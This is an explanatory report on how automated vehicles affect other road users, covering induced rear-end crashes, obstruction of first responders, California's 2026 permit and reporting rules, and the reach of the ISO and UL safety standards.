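# Testing automated vehicles for their effects on other road users

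## What a driving test measures and what it can miss

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that a computer can drive without human supervision. Several companies run fleets of them as taxis. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, had opened its service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Baidu runs a similar service in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. A regulator deciding whether to approve such a vehicle looks mostly at evidence that it can drive, such as whether it keeps to its lane, notices a pedestrian and stops in time. Much less of the evidence concerns how the vehicle affects the people around it.

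If a plastic bag blows across a city street in front of an automated vehicle doing 30 miles an hour, the software may mistake it for something solid and brake hard to a stop. The vehicle hits nothing, but the driver behind, who had no reason to expect a stop, may run into the back of it or swerve and hit a cyclist. An examiner who scores the vehicle on whether it avoids a collision with whatever is ahead would still pass it.

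Crashes much like this one have happened. In December 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation into Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. NHTSA (2022) cited three reports of a Cruise vehicle braking hard because another road user was approaching quickly from behind, who then hit it. NHTSA's closing document, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), reports ten crashes to which Cruise vehicles contributed by braking hard. Four of them involved a vulnerable road user (someone without a car body around them, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist) and caused an injury.

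Cruise recalled the software and gave three possible causes. The software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could lose precision when the follower was very near, or the software could react wrongly to "a perceived risk ahead" unrelated to the follower. The plastic bag is an example of the last cause, but NHTSA did not say how many of the ten crashes happened that way.

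### The terms

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together drive a vehicle. SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives or supervises. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help, within the conditions its makers built it for, and at Level 5 it can do so wherever a person could drive. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's testing permits, counts only Levels 3 to 5 as an ADS in its rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

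An ADS performs the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. The California DMV's definition includes lights, horn, signals and gestures, so the task covers some communication with other people. The definition excludes "strategic functions" such as the choice of destinations and waypoints. An operator that routes forty empty taxis down one narrow street has therefore made no mistake in the dynamic driving task, even if residents have to wait a long time to get out.

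The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the company designed the system to drive. It limits what any test result can show, so a pass on dry city streets is not evidence of how the system would drive on a motorway in fog.

A competence test checks whether the vehicle can perform specific parts of the driving task, and testers usually score it by whether the vehicle avoids a collision. A safety case is broader. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California requires the company to argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". That list does not include delay itself, though delaying an ambulance on its way to a patient could plausibly count as "exacerbating injury".

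Both kinds of evidence need a baseline to compare the vehicle with, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a fleet occasionally brakes for no reason. It may look fine compared with average human drivers, who also do this and get hit from behind, but poor compared with a careful driver who checks the mirror before braking. If the baseline is the same street without the vehicle, every crash caused by the braking counts against the fleet.

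### Why the examiner records a pass

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same University of Michigan work, describes a competence test modelled on the human driving licence test. One of its scenarios is the cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated vehicle. The team defines each case by the difference in speed between the two vehicles and the gap between them as the manoeuvre begins. From these it calculates the least deceleration that would prevent a collision, then grades the case's difficulty by how often human drivers in recorded traffic braked that sharply. The team runs each case three times, and the vehicle passes the case if no run ends in a collision.

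Neither number describes a car behind the vehicle. Each case is scored one if a crash happens and zero if none does, so a vehicle that brakes twice as hard as necessary gets the same mark as one that brakes only as hard as it must. Because the test penalises braking too little but not braking too much, a developer who cared only about passing would do well to make the vehicle brake whenever there was any doubt.

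Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They present the competence test as one half of an assessment, and they give a hard stop that causes a rear-end crash as an example of what an assessor must also consider.

### Six kinds of effect on other people

An automated vehicle affects other road users when its driving changes the risk, movement or delay of people outside it. The six kinds of effect below leave different amounts of evidence, from a crash report to no trace.

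A direct collision is the most obvious effect an automated vehicle can have on another road user. In April 2025 an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, collided with a person on an e-bike at a San Francisco junction. Zoox (2025) told the state that the cyclist set off before the light turned green and then veered left across the robotaxi's path, and that the vehicle braked hard but could not avoid contact. Whoever was at fault, a test for collisions at least covers this kind of event.

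An induced crash is one that the vehicle's behaviour helps to bring about, whether or not anyone hits the vehicle. Zoox has had these too. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), sent to the company that May, described the risk from sudden braking as "particularly acute" for people behind, who cannot reasonably anticipate it. The agency closed the inquiry ten months later. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) lists hard braking as a factor in four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users and three involving injuries. One of the four did not meet the conditions for a report under the federal crash-reporting order, so a count based on those reports alone would have missed it.

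A crash is "induced" if it would not have happened without the braking. That can be true even when the person behind should have kept a proper distance, which is often the case and may determine who pays. NHTSA judged that the vehicles "contributed", which allows for the other party having contributed too.

Driving that forces someone else to brake or swerve could, with worse luck, have caused a crash. Zoox recalled the software on 332 vehicles after finding that they sometimes crossed the lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*. If another driver is in the lane that the vehicle drifts into, that driver has to brake or move over. When the driver does so in time, there is no crash to report.

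Near misses can also frighten people or deter them from using the street. Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026) describes Waymo vehicles that repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and others that drove through construction zones at speed. A child or road worker who jumps clear of a vehicle is unhurt, but the child's parents may decide against letting her walk to the bus alone. A count of injuries would not include that harm to the family.

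Obstruction and delay matter most when the person delayed is on the way to an emergency. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a remote worker then guided it back out. Nobody was hurt, but Zoox recalled the software and listed impeding first responders as one of the risks.

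A vehicle can also obstruct a street by doing what its designers intended. When an ADS cannot continue, it falls back to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. That stop may be sensible for the vehicle but block the only lane out of a fire station. California's reporting term for a serious case, vehicle immobilization, applies when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue the driving task, and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A vehicle that blocks an ambulance for two minutes and then moves off by itself does not seem to fit that definition. A crash count would not help much either, because NHTSA found no crash or injury in any of the Cruise immobilizations it reviewed. NHTSA thought the risk depended heavily on where the vehicle stood and whether others could see it.

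Risk can also shift from one group of road users to another. In Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle with a safety driver aboard braked for a cyclist riding alongside, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Zoox later called the braking unnecessarily hard. It protected the cyclist only slightly, if at all, and led to the motorcyclist's crash. This was also an induced crash, as the kinds overlap. One crash cannot show that motorcyclists as a group are worse off, but it does show how they could become so while the total number of crashes falls. The company's preliminary view was that the behaviour was not a defect, because such situations were rare and the harm in them was low. That is a reasonable argument about total harm, but it does not address how the risk to motorcyclists changes.

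### Where competence and effect overlap

Competence and effects on other road users overlap, so it would be wrong to treat them as separate things that need separate tests. Not hitting pedestrians is a central part of driving, and every serious competence test already measures it.

Regulators also use both descriptions. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about driverless vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Those are effects on other people, but NHTSA (2026) called the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency", which describes a lack of competence. The accompanying press release, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, lists "National Competency Standards" among the work the agency has begun.

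The plastic bag case fits both descriptions too. The vehicle misread a harmless object, which is a failure of perception. Cruise's remedy for its braking problem also addressed competence, since the software updates included improvements to perception, prediction and planning. So someone could fairly argue that a good enough competence test would catch the whole problem by putting a bag on the test track and failing any vehicle that brakes for it.

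A test of the vehicle alone would catch some of these effects. But a mistake that affects nobody on an empty road may put a cyclist in hospital in dense traffic. The size of the effect depends on who is nearby and how they react, which such a test doesn't measure. A vehicle can also affect others without making a mistake. If it brakes hard to avoid a child and the car behind hits it, hardly anyone would want it to have done otherwise. An effect on others is therefore not a fault in itself, and a regulator needs a baseline before calling it one.

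Liu and colleagues distinguish reactive from interactive behaviour. Reactive behaviour is how the vehicle copes with a hazard that comes at it. Interactive behaviour covers whether the vehicle tends to put itself in danger, for instance by lingering in another driver's blind spot, and whether it limits secondary incidents, such as a crash behind it. Ordinary tests score reactive behaviour. Everyone in the dispute agrees that vehicles must not hit pedestrians, but they disagree about the effects that ordinary tests leave out, and about who should look for them and when.

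There are four main views on how to assess the safety of automated vehicles. The first is that a vehicle should perform a fixed list of tasks before approval. NHTSA is moving in this direction and plans tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", though Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that it has not yet proposed a rule. The second is to compare the vehicles' collisions and injuries on real roads with those of human drivers over the same distance. The third, held by Liu and colleagues among others, is to test the driving system in simulated traffic and count crashes among all the other vehicles in the simulation, called background vehicles, as well as its own. The fourth is that regulators should supervise the vehicles after approval and have penalties ready, because some problems will appear only on the road. For example, Moon's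 *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that California will impose a penalty when a robotaxi blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes.

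## What California requires for a permit

In California, a company tests its own automated vehicles and sends the DMV the results, with a description of why it believes the system is safe. The DMV decides whether to grant a permit based on those documents. There is no driving test, and the rules do not provide for a DMV examiner to ride in the vehicle or to follow it and see what happens behind it. The DMV is therefore unlikely to see anything the company does not have to record.

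The state adopted the current rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV called them the most comprehensive in the country in that day's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The legal text is in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7, which covers testing, and its *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8, which covers deployment. Deployment means letting the public operate the vehicles, selling or leasing them, or charging for rides and deliveries.

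### The three stages

Before using public roads, a company must test its vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble each intended operational design domain as closely as practicable. The company must also itself determine that the vehicle is safe to drive in those domains. It can then apply for a drivered testing permit, which allows tests on public roads with a trained person in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The California DMV charges $3,600 for the first ten vehicles and twenty drivers, and requires proof that the company could pay $5 million in damages. The DMV sets no minimum mileage for this first permit.

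The company needs a driverless testing permit to test without a person in the driver's seat. For an ordinary light vehicle, it must first drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver, on public roads throughout the operational design domain. The requirement is 10,000 miles for a low-speed vehicle, which has a top speed between 20 and 25 miles an hour, and 500,000 miles for a heavy-duty vehicle, which is rated at 10,001 pounds or more and used mainly to carry goods. Up to 400,000 of the heavy-duty miles may be driven outside California if the company files the same reports for them.

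To get a deployment permit, a company must drive the same number of test miles again with nobody in the driver's seat. A light robotaxi fleet has therefore driven at least 100,000 test miles before it takes a fare, and a driverless truck fleet has driven at least a million before deployment. Under the California DMV's adopted text, a light vehicle that still needs a person in the driver's seat, such as a Level 3 car, can go straight from the first stage to the third, although the department's press release described every company as going through all three.

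The 50,000 miles required for light vehicles is not a large figure, since ten cars driving 100 miles a day each would finish in fifty days. No section sets a number of collisions or hard stops that would void the miles, although the DMV receives the past year's reports of both and can refuse a permit because of them. The most important requirement for other road users is that the miles cover the whole operational design domain, because that puts the vehicle among the cyclists, buses and delivery vans it will meet later. But the company does not have to drive any set share of the miles in heavy traffic or record how anyone reacted.

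A company that wants to widen its permit must apply again and drive another 25,000 miles for a light vehicle, 10,000 for a low-speed one or 250,000 for a heavy one. New areas, new types of road, different hours and an increase of more than 15 miles an hour in top speed all count as widening. A software update does not count, even if it changes how readily the vehicle brakes. Testing permits last two years, while a deployment permit stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

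### The safety case

At every stage, the company must describe its safety case, covering cybersecurity, operational safety, functional safety, safety of the intended function and artificial intelligence (AI) safety. The rules don't define these terms. Engineers ordinarily use "functional safety" for hazards caused by a fault, such as a failed brake sensor. Safety of the intended function concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a vehicle braking for a plastic bag. Operational safety is normally about how the company runs the fleet, including maintenance and remote staff. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes AI safety as dealing with risks unique to machine learning.

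The California DMV receives a description of the evidence rather than all of the evidence, which it thought might be "highly technical and voluminous". It may bring in outside experts to review what it receives. It does not prescribe a single standard because, in its view, none yet covers all of automated driving, so each company explains which standards and methods it used. That is reasonable for a regulator in a young field, but it lets each company choose the baseline. One company could treat being hit from behind as a hazard to reduce, while another could attribute such crashes to drivers who follow too closely, and both descriptions would be complete.

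The description can also go out of date. The DMV proposed requiring companies to send a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but dropped the idea after companies objected that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome. The DMV now receives a new description when a company files an application or when the DMV requests one. The companies' objection is partly reasonable, because developers change their software frequently. But software caused the sudden braking that led to the Cruise recall, and a later update could reintroduce the same fault without any new application.

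Section 227.02(xx) of the testing rules lists fourteen "core safety information elements" that the description must include. A company can leave one out if it justifies the omission. The table shows how each element relates to people outside the vehicle.

| Core element | What the text asks about people outside the vehicle |
|---|---|
| 1. Use case | May include types of interaction with other road users, fleet size and likely hazards |
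| 2. Operational design domain* | Nothing by name, though it determines whom the vehicle will meet |
| 3. Non-proprietary aspects of system design | Nothing |
| 4. Vehicle integration | Nothing |
| 5. Validation and verification testing | Nothing by name; may include how tests cover known and unknown unsafe scenarios |
| 6. Safety-relevant human-machine interactions | Nothing by name |
| 7. Safety management systems | Nothing by name; must include examples of past safety incidents and what the company did |
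| 8. Fleet operations and maintenance | Nothing |
| 9. Remote operations* | Nothing by name; must include response times and communication delays |
| 10. Incident response and analysis | Must include how the company shares information with others, such as first responders |
| 11. Post-crash response and data | Must include support for other road users after a crash |
| 12. First responder interactions* | The whole element |
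| 13. Cybersecurity | Nothing |
| 14. Misuse mitigation* | May include how the system protects the public when someone misuses the vehicle |

*Driverless testing and deployment only.

Five of the fourteen mention people outside the vehicle. Incident response and post-crash response apply once something has gone wrong, first responder interactions concern emergency crews, and misuse mitigation concerns people who abuse the vehicle. Only the use case deals with ordinary driving among other people, and there the text uses the optional "may". A thorough company would still discuss induced crashes, since it has to argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk of injury to anyone, but a less thorough one could describe the hazards in front of the vehicle and leave out those behind it.

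### What the company certifies

Some requirements are promises by the company. Under paragraph 228.08(a)(12) of the deployment rules, the company certifies that its system is designed to obey the California Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except when breaking them is necessary to enhance the safety of "the vehicle's occupants and/or other road users". The testing rules have the same certification in 227.42(f)(6), with "others" in place of "other road users".

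Traffic law protects other people in many ways, so the promise to obey it is valuable. But the "and/or" makes the exception wide, because enhancing the occupants' safety is enough on its own. If a vehicle crosses a solid line to get its passenger away from a drifting car, and a cyclist has to swerve into the kerb, the manoeuvre has still enhanced the occupant's safety. The wording does not require the company to show that it weighed the cyclist's. Human test drivers have a similar exception, but theirs refers to "others, including vulnerable road users", and the California DMV did not include those extra words in the exception for the automated system.

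For driverless vehicles, the company must also certify that the system can detect active emergency vehicles and first responders, and respond to them as the Vehicle Code requires. Since 1 July 2026, companies with light driverless vehicles have had to certify that emergency officials can reach their staff within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a voice device on the vehicle. The staff must be able to immobilize the vehicle, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Each company must publish a plan that explains to fire crews and police how to approach the vehicle, switch off its power and get it off the road.

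The thirty-second limit covers only answering a call, not clearing a lane. An earlier draft would have required companies to state how quickly they could retrieve a stopped vehicle, how many people they had for the job and where those people were. The California DMV removed this requirement because the answers change with the fleet and the area, but it kept a general description of who does what. The department's press release also listed access to manual override systems as a requirement, but the adopted text applies only to vehicles that have such a system, and some vehicles without a steering wheel have none.

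### Who decides that the risk is acceptable

Under paragraph 228.08(a)(15) of the deployment rules, the manufacturer certifies that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads. The state makes a separate judgement under 228.10(e)(2). The manufacturer must satisfy the DMV, on the information and certifications submitted, that the system meets the standard of no unreasonable risk, which is the same standard the safety case argues for. The old standard was that the vehicles "are safe to operate on public roads".

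Under section 227.30, the California DMV approves a testing permit application that is sufficient and meets all the requirements. Under section 227.44, the DMV may refuse an application if it finds the same unreasonable risk.

Neither finding has a numerical threshold, and both can cover people outside the vehicle. The DMV therefore already has the legal power to judge vehicles by their effects on others, and could refuse a permit to a fleet whose braking kept causing crashes behind it. Whether it can use that power depends on the data it receives.

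### What the company counts

Of the rules' requirements, the reports come closest to measurement. The California DMV did not require the new reports from test fleets until 120 days after the rules took effect.

A reportable braking event, under section 227.66, has to meet four conditions:

- The vehicle is in autonomous mode on a road with a posted limit of 35 miles an hour or more.
- It brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared, which is about half the acceleration of gravity.
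- It keeps that up for at least half a second.
- It loses at least 3 metres per second, or roughly 7 miles an hour.

For each event, the company reports the time, the place, the loss of speed and the hardest braking over any half-second. It also reports the type of object the system reacted to, how far away the object was and how fast the gap was closing. The company can list the object type as "no recognized object", which should reveal some false alarms.

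All of this describes what was in front of the vehicle. The company does not report whether anyone was behind, how close they were, or whether they braked, swerved or crashed. A stop on an empty road and the same stop with a motorcyclist ten metres behind would produce identical entries. Adding this information need not be hard in principle, since the Cruise software evidently tracked vehicles approaching from behind. But the DMV had been moving towards less detail. In its draft, it asked for a full account of what contributed to each event and what the company did about it, but it removed this request because staff would have had to review the events by hand.

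The speed cutoff for reporting excludes more braking events. If a vehicle brakes from 30 miles an hour to a standstill for a plastic bag on a street with a 30 mph limit, the stop does not count as a reportable event. The California DMV set the cutoff because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and because it did not want reports of harmless or even praiseworthy stops to mislead the public about safety. Both reasons make sense for cars following cars, but they apply less well to slow city streets, where cyclists and scooter riders travel close behind and a minor collision can put someone in hospital.

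A company must submit braking reports monthly while it tests, and must include the past year's braking events in its application for driverless testing or deployment. The deployment rules don't require these reports. A company that keeps a testing permit must keep reporting on its test vehicles, but not on its public fleet, which may be many times larger. The DMV can still ask about particular incidents.

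Vehicle immobilization, the serious kind of stop described in section 1, gets better treatment. Under section 227.58 the company reports how many minutes the vehicle stood in the lane before anyone drove it, what staff tried first and how it was finally moved. It also states whether the vehicle:

- blocked an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station
- interfered with the scene of an emergency
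- stopped on rail tracks
- was one of several from the same company blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other

Those are effects on other people, and the duty to report them continues after deployment, with quarterly reports instead of monthly ones. This is the clearest case in the rules of a company having to measure what its vehicles do to others, though it does not have to record how long an ambulance waited or how many people sat in the queue. When reporting how the vehicle got moving, a company may answer that it followed a command from a remote assistant, who advises the system but does not drive. Yet the definition mentions only retrieval, a driver on the spot and a remote driver. A company could reasonably read it as excluding a vehicle that blocked a lane for ten minutes and left on an assistant's advice.

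The third new report covers any "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", which section 227.02(aa) defines as a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The definition includes degraded performance. Under section 227.56, a company reports each case in which a test driver took over because of such a failure, even if a simulation suggests that no harm would have followed. The company can select "actions of other road users" as a cause, but the report cannot record how the vehicle affected those road users.

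Companies must also send the DMV the crash reports they file with NHTSA for crashes in California. Using the same reports saves duplicate work, but California's requirement then has the same gaps as the federal order, including one that left out a Zoox braking collision. If the federal government withdraws its order, California will keep the June 2025 version in force. Finally, companies report their mileage, which lets the DMV turn the other counts into rates.

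### Why disengagement reports went

The system failure report replaces California's best-known statistic, the number of disengagements, or times when the system switched off or a person took over. Companies had to report disengagements for years, but the California DMV now says that this gave no meaningful insight into safety. Test drivers often took over for routine reasons or out of caution, so a careful company could look worse than a careless one. Companies had made the same argument, and it is a good one against using the figures to rank them.

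The department overstates what it has given up, though. It describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, but the California DMV's earlier rules counted a disengagement only when the system detected a failure or when safe operation required the test driver to take over. A test driver might grab the wheel because the software has misjudged a gap and the vehicle is about to turn across a cyclist. The old rules clearly covered that. The new ones cover it only if the company regards a misjudgement as a malfunction, and it might well not. Some near misses that used to be recorded may therefore go unrecorded.

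The earlier rules, which dated from 2021 for deployment and 2022 for testing, required less in most other respects. They set no minimum mileage and required no safety case, only a copy of any safety assessment the company had already published. Companies reported disengagements once a year. They reported collisions on a state form within ten days if the vehicle's operation led to any injury or property damage. Vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more could not get a permit. The traffic-law promise for deployed vehicles and the manufacturer's certificate that it was satisfied with its own tests were almost word for word the same as in the 2026 rules. The 2026 rules mostly add requirements for more evidence about the vehicle. They also add ways to act on a vehicle already on the road, such as police notices of noncompliance, emergency geofencing and limits on a permit.

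### The Public Utilities Commission

A robotaxi company in California needs a DMV permit to drive its vehicles on public roads and a separate licence to carry passengers for hire, which comes from the California Public Utilities Commission. The DMV states that its permits do not replace any other licence a company needs. Companies may not charge passengers during testing. A company that only hauls freight does not need the commission's passenger authority.

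### Which effects the permit rules cover

The last table compares the DMV's main requirements with the six kinds of effect from section 1. "Measured" means the company must report a count or a quantity. "Described" means it only explains or certifies something, and "optional" means it may do so but doesn't have to. The traffic-law certification counts as describing an effect only to the extent that traffic law covers it.

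Crash reports include only some induced crashes, because the company must know about the crash and the crash must meet the federal conditions. Braking reports cover only the automated vehicle's part in the event. Nobody has to report whether people were frightened or stopped using a street. The DMV could perhaps detect a shift in risk by sorting crash reports by who was hurt, but no company has to make that comparison, and small test fleets would have too few crashes to reveal a shift.

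| Requirement | Direct collision | Induced crash | Forced braking or swerving | Fright and deterrence | Obstruction and delay | Shifted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test mileage | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Safety case | Described | Optional | Optional | Absent | Described | Absent |
| Traffic-law certification | Described | Described | Described | Absent | Described | Absent |
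| First responder plan and contact line | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Described | Absent |
| Crash reports | Measured | Partly measured | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Braking reports (test fleets only) | Absent | Partly measured | Partly measured | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Immobilization reports | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Measured for serious stops | Absent |
| System failure reports | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

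## The case for testing competence, and where it falls short

California lets each company choose its own tests. Supporters of competence testing want every vehicle to perform the same tasks before it carries passengers, as a learner driver takes a test before getting a licence.

### Why test competence

A competence test is repeatable. If another car repeatedly cuts in front of two vehicles at the same speed and gap, and only one of them crashes, the vehicles probably explain the difference, not the traffic they met. A tester can also repeat the tests after every software update. Nobody is at risk, because dummies or simulated cars take the place of people. A regulator who relies on crash records learns about a fault only after it has hurt someone.

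Many tasks in competence tests already involve other road users. Liu and colleagues built their licence-style test around 14 scenarios that represent 71.5% of crashes in the city driving they studied. These include traffic signals, cut-ins and encounters with vulnerable road users. They drew the cut-in cases from 11,701 recorded examples and left out any that needed harder braking than human drivers had managed, so that the test would not require the impossible. The test is still demanding enough that Autoware, an open-source driving system, failed at least six of the 14 scenarios.

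Liu and colleagues also cite research in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is right, basic driving skill matters more than handling rare emergencies, and a fixed list can test basic skill well. Better skill would also prevent some of the crashes behind the vehicle, since software that recognised a plastic bag would not brake for it.

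The comparison with the human driving test has a weakness, though. A human test can be short because the examiner can assume that a learner recognises a person in unusual clothes and knows to keep away from a fire. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that engineers have historically left the driver to deal with surprises and to notice when conditions are too difficult. An ADS has to do both itself, and it may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person if its training data contains too few people in yellow.

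No fixed list of tests could include every situation like that, which is the main reason for having a safety case as well. In a safety case, the company can draw on hazard analysis, simulation and fleet records as well as test results. A sensible regulator would probably want fixed tests for the common tasks and a safety case for everything else.

### What the main standards cover

Liu and colleagues argue that the existing programmes and standards are all "vehicle-centric", meaning that they examine how well the vehicle's systems work and not how the vehicle affects the traffic around it. This criticism is fairer to some of the programmes and standards than to others.

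New-car assessment programmes rate new models for buyers, mainly on how well they protect people in a crash and how well features such as automatic emergency braking work. Those features can also protect people outside the car. A 2022 NHTSA notice sets out plans to add emergency braking for pedestrians and a system that intervenes when another vehicle is in the blind spot. It also discusses false-positive tests for lane departure warnings, so the idea of checking whether a system acts needlessly is not new. But these programmes test one feature at a time in a car that a person drives, so they do not assess how a vehicle drives itself through traffic.

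ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) excludes nominal performance, or how well those systems work when nothing has gone wrong.

ISO 26262 does cover people outside the vehicle, however. It counts physical injury to anyone as harm, and engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how controllable it is. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through the timely reactions of "the persons involved", and notes that these can include people near the outside of the vehicle. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) quote this definition in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* as if it covered only the driver, which makes the standard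 look narrower than it is.

An engineer assessing a fault that causes sudden braking can therefore consider the driver behind. But the standard treats that driver partly as a safeguard, so if the driver could usually stop in time, the hazard counts as more controllable and the safety requirements become less strict.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's intended function is inadequate, such as braking for a plastic bag. The cause may be inadequate sensors or software, or something the designers left out of the specification. A specification that ignores the vehicle behind could be incomplete in this sense, so the standard can cover induced crashes. It also covers help from remote staff where that help could create a hazard (ISO, 2022). Liu and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say that this kind of safety work does not address how a vehicle interacts with traffic.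 Their definition of behavioural safety closely follows the wording of ISO 21448, but changes the source of the hazard from an inadequate function to unsafe behaviour in traffic.

Koopman and Widen make a stronger case about what ISO 21448 emphasises. They explain that the standard assumes most losses will come from crashes and takes its definition of harm from ISO 26262. A blocked fire engine fits that definition only if someone is hurt as a result.

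ISO 34502 provides a framework for testing with scenarios, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a companion to ISO 21448. Published lists of behavioural competencies similarly divide driving into tasks, such as following another car or obeying a signal. Other people appear in many of these scenarios, usually as a problem the vehicle has to solve. The result reflects what happens to them afterwards only if the tester scores it.

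The charge is least fair to UL 4600, a standard for safety cases written for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL's (2023) summary of the third edition includes interactions with pedestrians and the ways other road users can create or reduce risk. One example is a fire scene where a crowd is in the street among hoses and burning debris, and injured people are calling for robotaxis to take them to hospital. The company may exclude such scenes from the vehicle's operational design domain, but it must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk.

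UL applies the same reasoning to snow. A company that excludes snow from its vehicle's operating conditions must still deal with an unexpected snowfall, perhaps by arguing that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that this will happen rarely enough. That argument concerns how a stopped vehicle affects the street. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* lists other additions to the third edition on emergency responders, vulnerable road users and crashed vehicles left in unsafe positions.

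The weakness of UL 4600 is that a company argues its own safety case and may not have to measure anything about the driver behind its vehicle. Much of the standard is a checklist of what Koopman, one of its main contributors, called "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider" in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. His *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that an independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessor can work for the same company, which does not have to publish the case. UL also leaves open how much risk society should accept.

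UL 4600 counts injury and damage to people, animals, property and the environment as losses. Koopman and Widen would also count "negative societal externalities", meaning burdens that fall on everyone else, such as the time a fire crew spends moving a robotaxi out of its way.

So these standards do consider people outside the vehicle, and ISO has published separate guidance on how automated vehicles should signal to them, *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* (2025). But a company could probably satisfy most of the standards without measuring how its vehicle changes the way other people drive, walk or cycle. This problem, which competence tests share, is narrower than the term "vehicle-centric" suggests.

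### Scripted road users do not react

In many tests, the other road users follow a script. In the University of Michigan's cut-in test, the other car changes lane at a constant speed along a fixed curve, whatever the automated vehicle does. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines a testing scenario as everyone's starting state plus every action that the other vehicles will take, which means that only the automated vehicle can respond to anything.

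Suppose an automated vehicle creeps towards a crossing as a woman steps off the kerb. She cannot tell whether it will stop, so she jumps back into the path of a cyclist. On a test track, a dummy on a motorised sled would keep crossing at its set speed, and the vehicle would stop in time and pass the test. The result could not show the vehicle's effect on the woman and the cyclist, because the dummy cannot react to the vehicle as she did.

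The tester could add road users that react, starting with a car behind, and would learn a lot from even a simple one. Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 30 miles an hour and must stop for an obstacle, and braking at 3 metres per second squared would be enough. A car is following one second, or about 13 metres, behind. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so the car needs about 35 metres to stop.

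If the automated vehicle brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it stops in 30 metres. The driver behind then has about 43 metres and stops safely. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 11 metres, and the driver behind has only 25 metres and hits the automated vehicle. Both kinds of braking would pass a test that left out the car behind.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the cars, though. A second car two seconds behind has about 38 metres and stops in time even when the automated vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². Someone therefore has to choose what following distance and reaction time to assume, and a company will prefer to assume attentive drivers who keep their distance.

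Engineers have some experience writing down such assumptions. *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022), from the engineering association IEEE, describes a standard on what behaviour a vehicle should treat as reasonably foreseeable from other road users. The overview cites a rule that lets a lane-keeping system assume the car ahead will brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. As Shinde and colleagues point out, the standard concerns what the vehicle can expect of other people. A test with a reacting driver also needs to consider what that driver can expect of the vehicle.

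Adding one car to a test is not always enough. If its driver may swerve as well as brake, the tester needs another road user in the next lane, and each addition multiplies the number of possible cases. Zhou and colleagues keep this manageable by modelling only the six nearest road users. They end a scenario and start a new one when that group changes or when the automated vehicle changes lane. This is reasonable for finding out whether the automated vehicle will crash, but a driver who swerves around the automated vehicle may hit someone else a few seconds later, after the scenario has ended.

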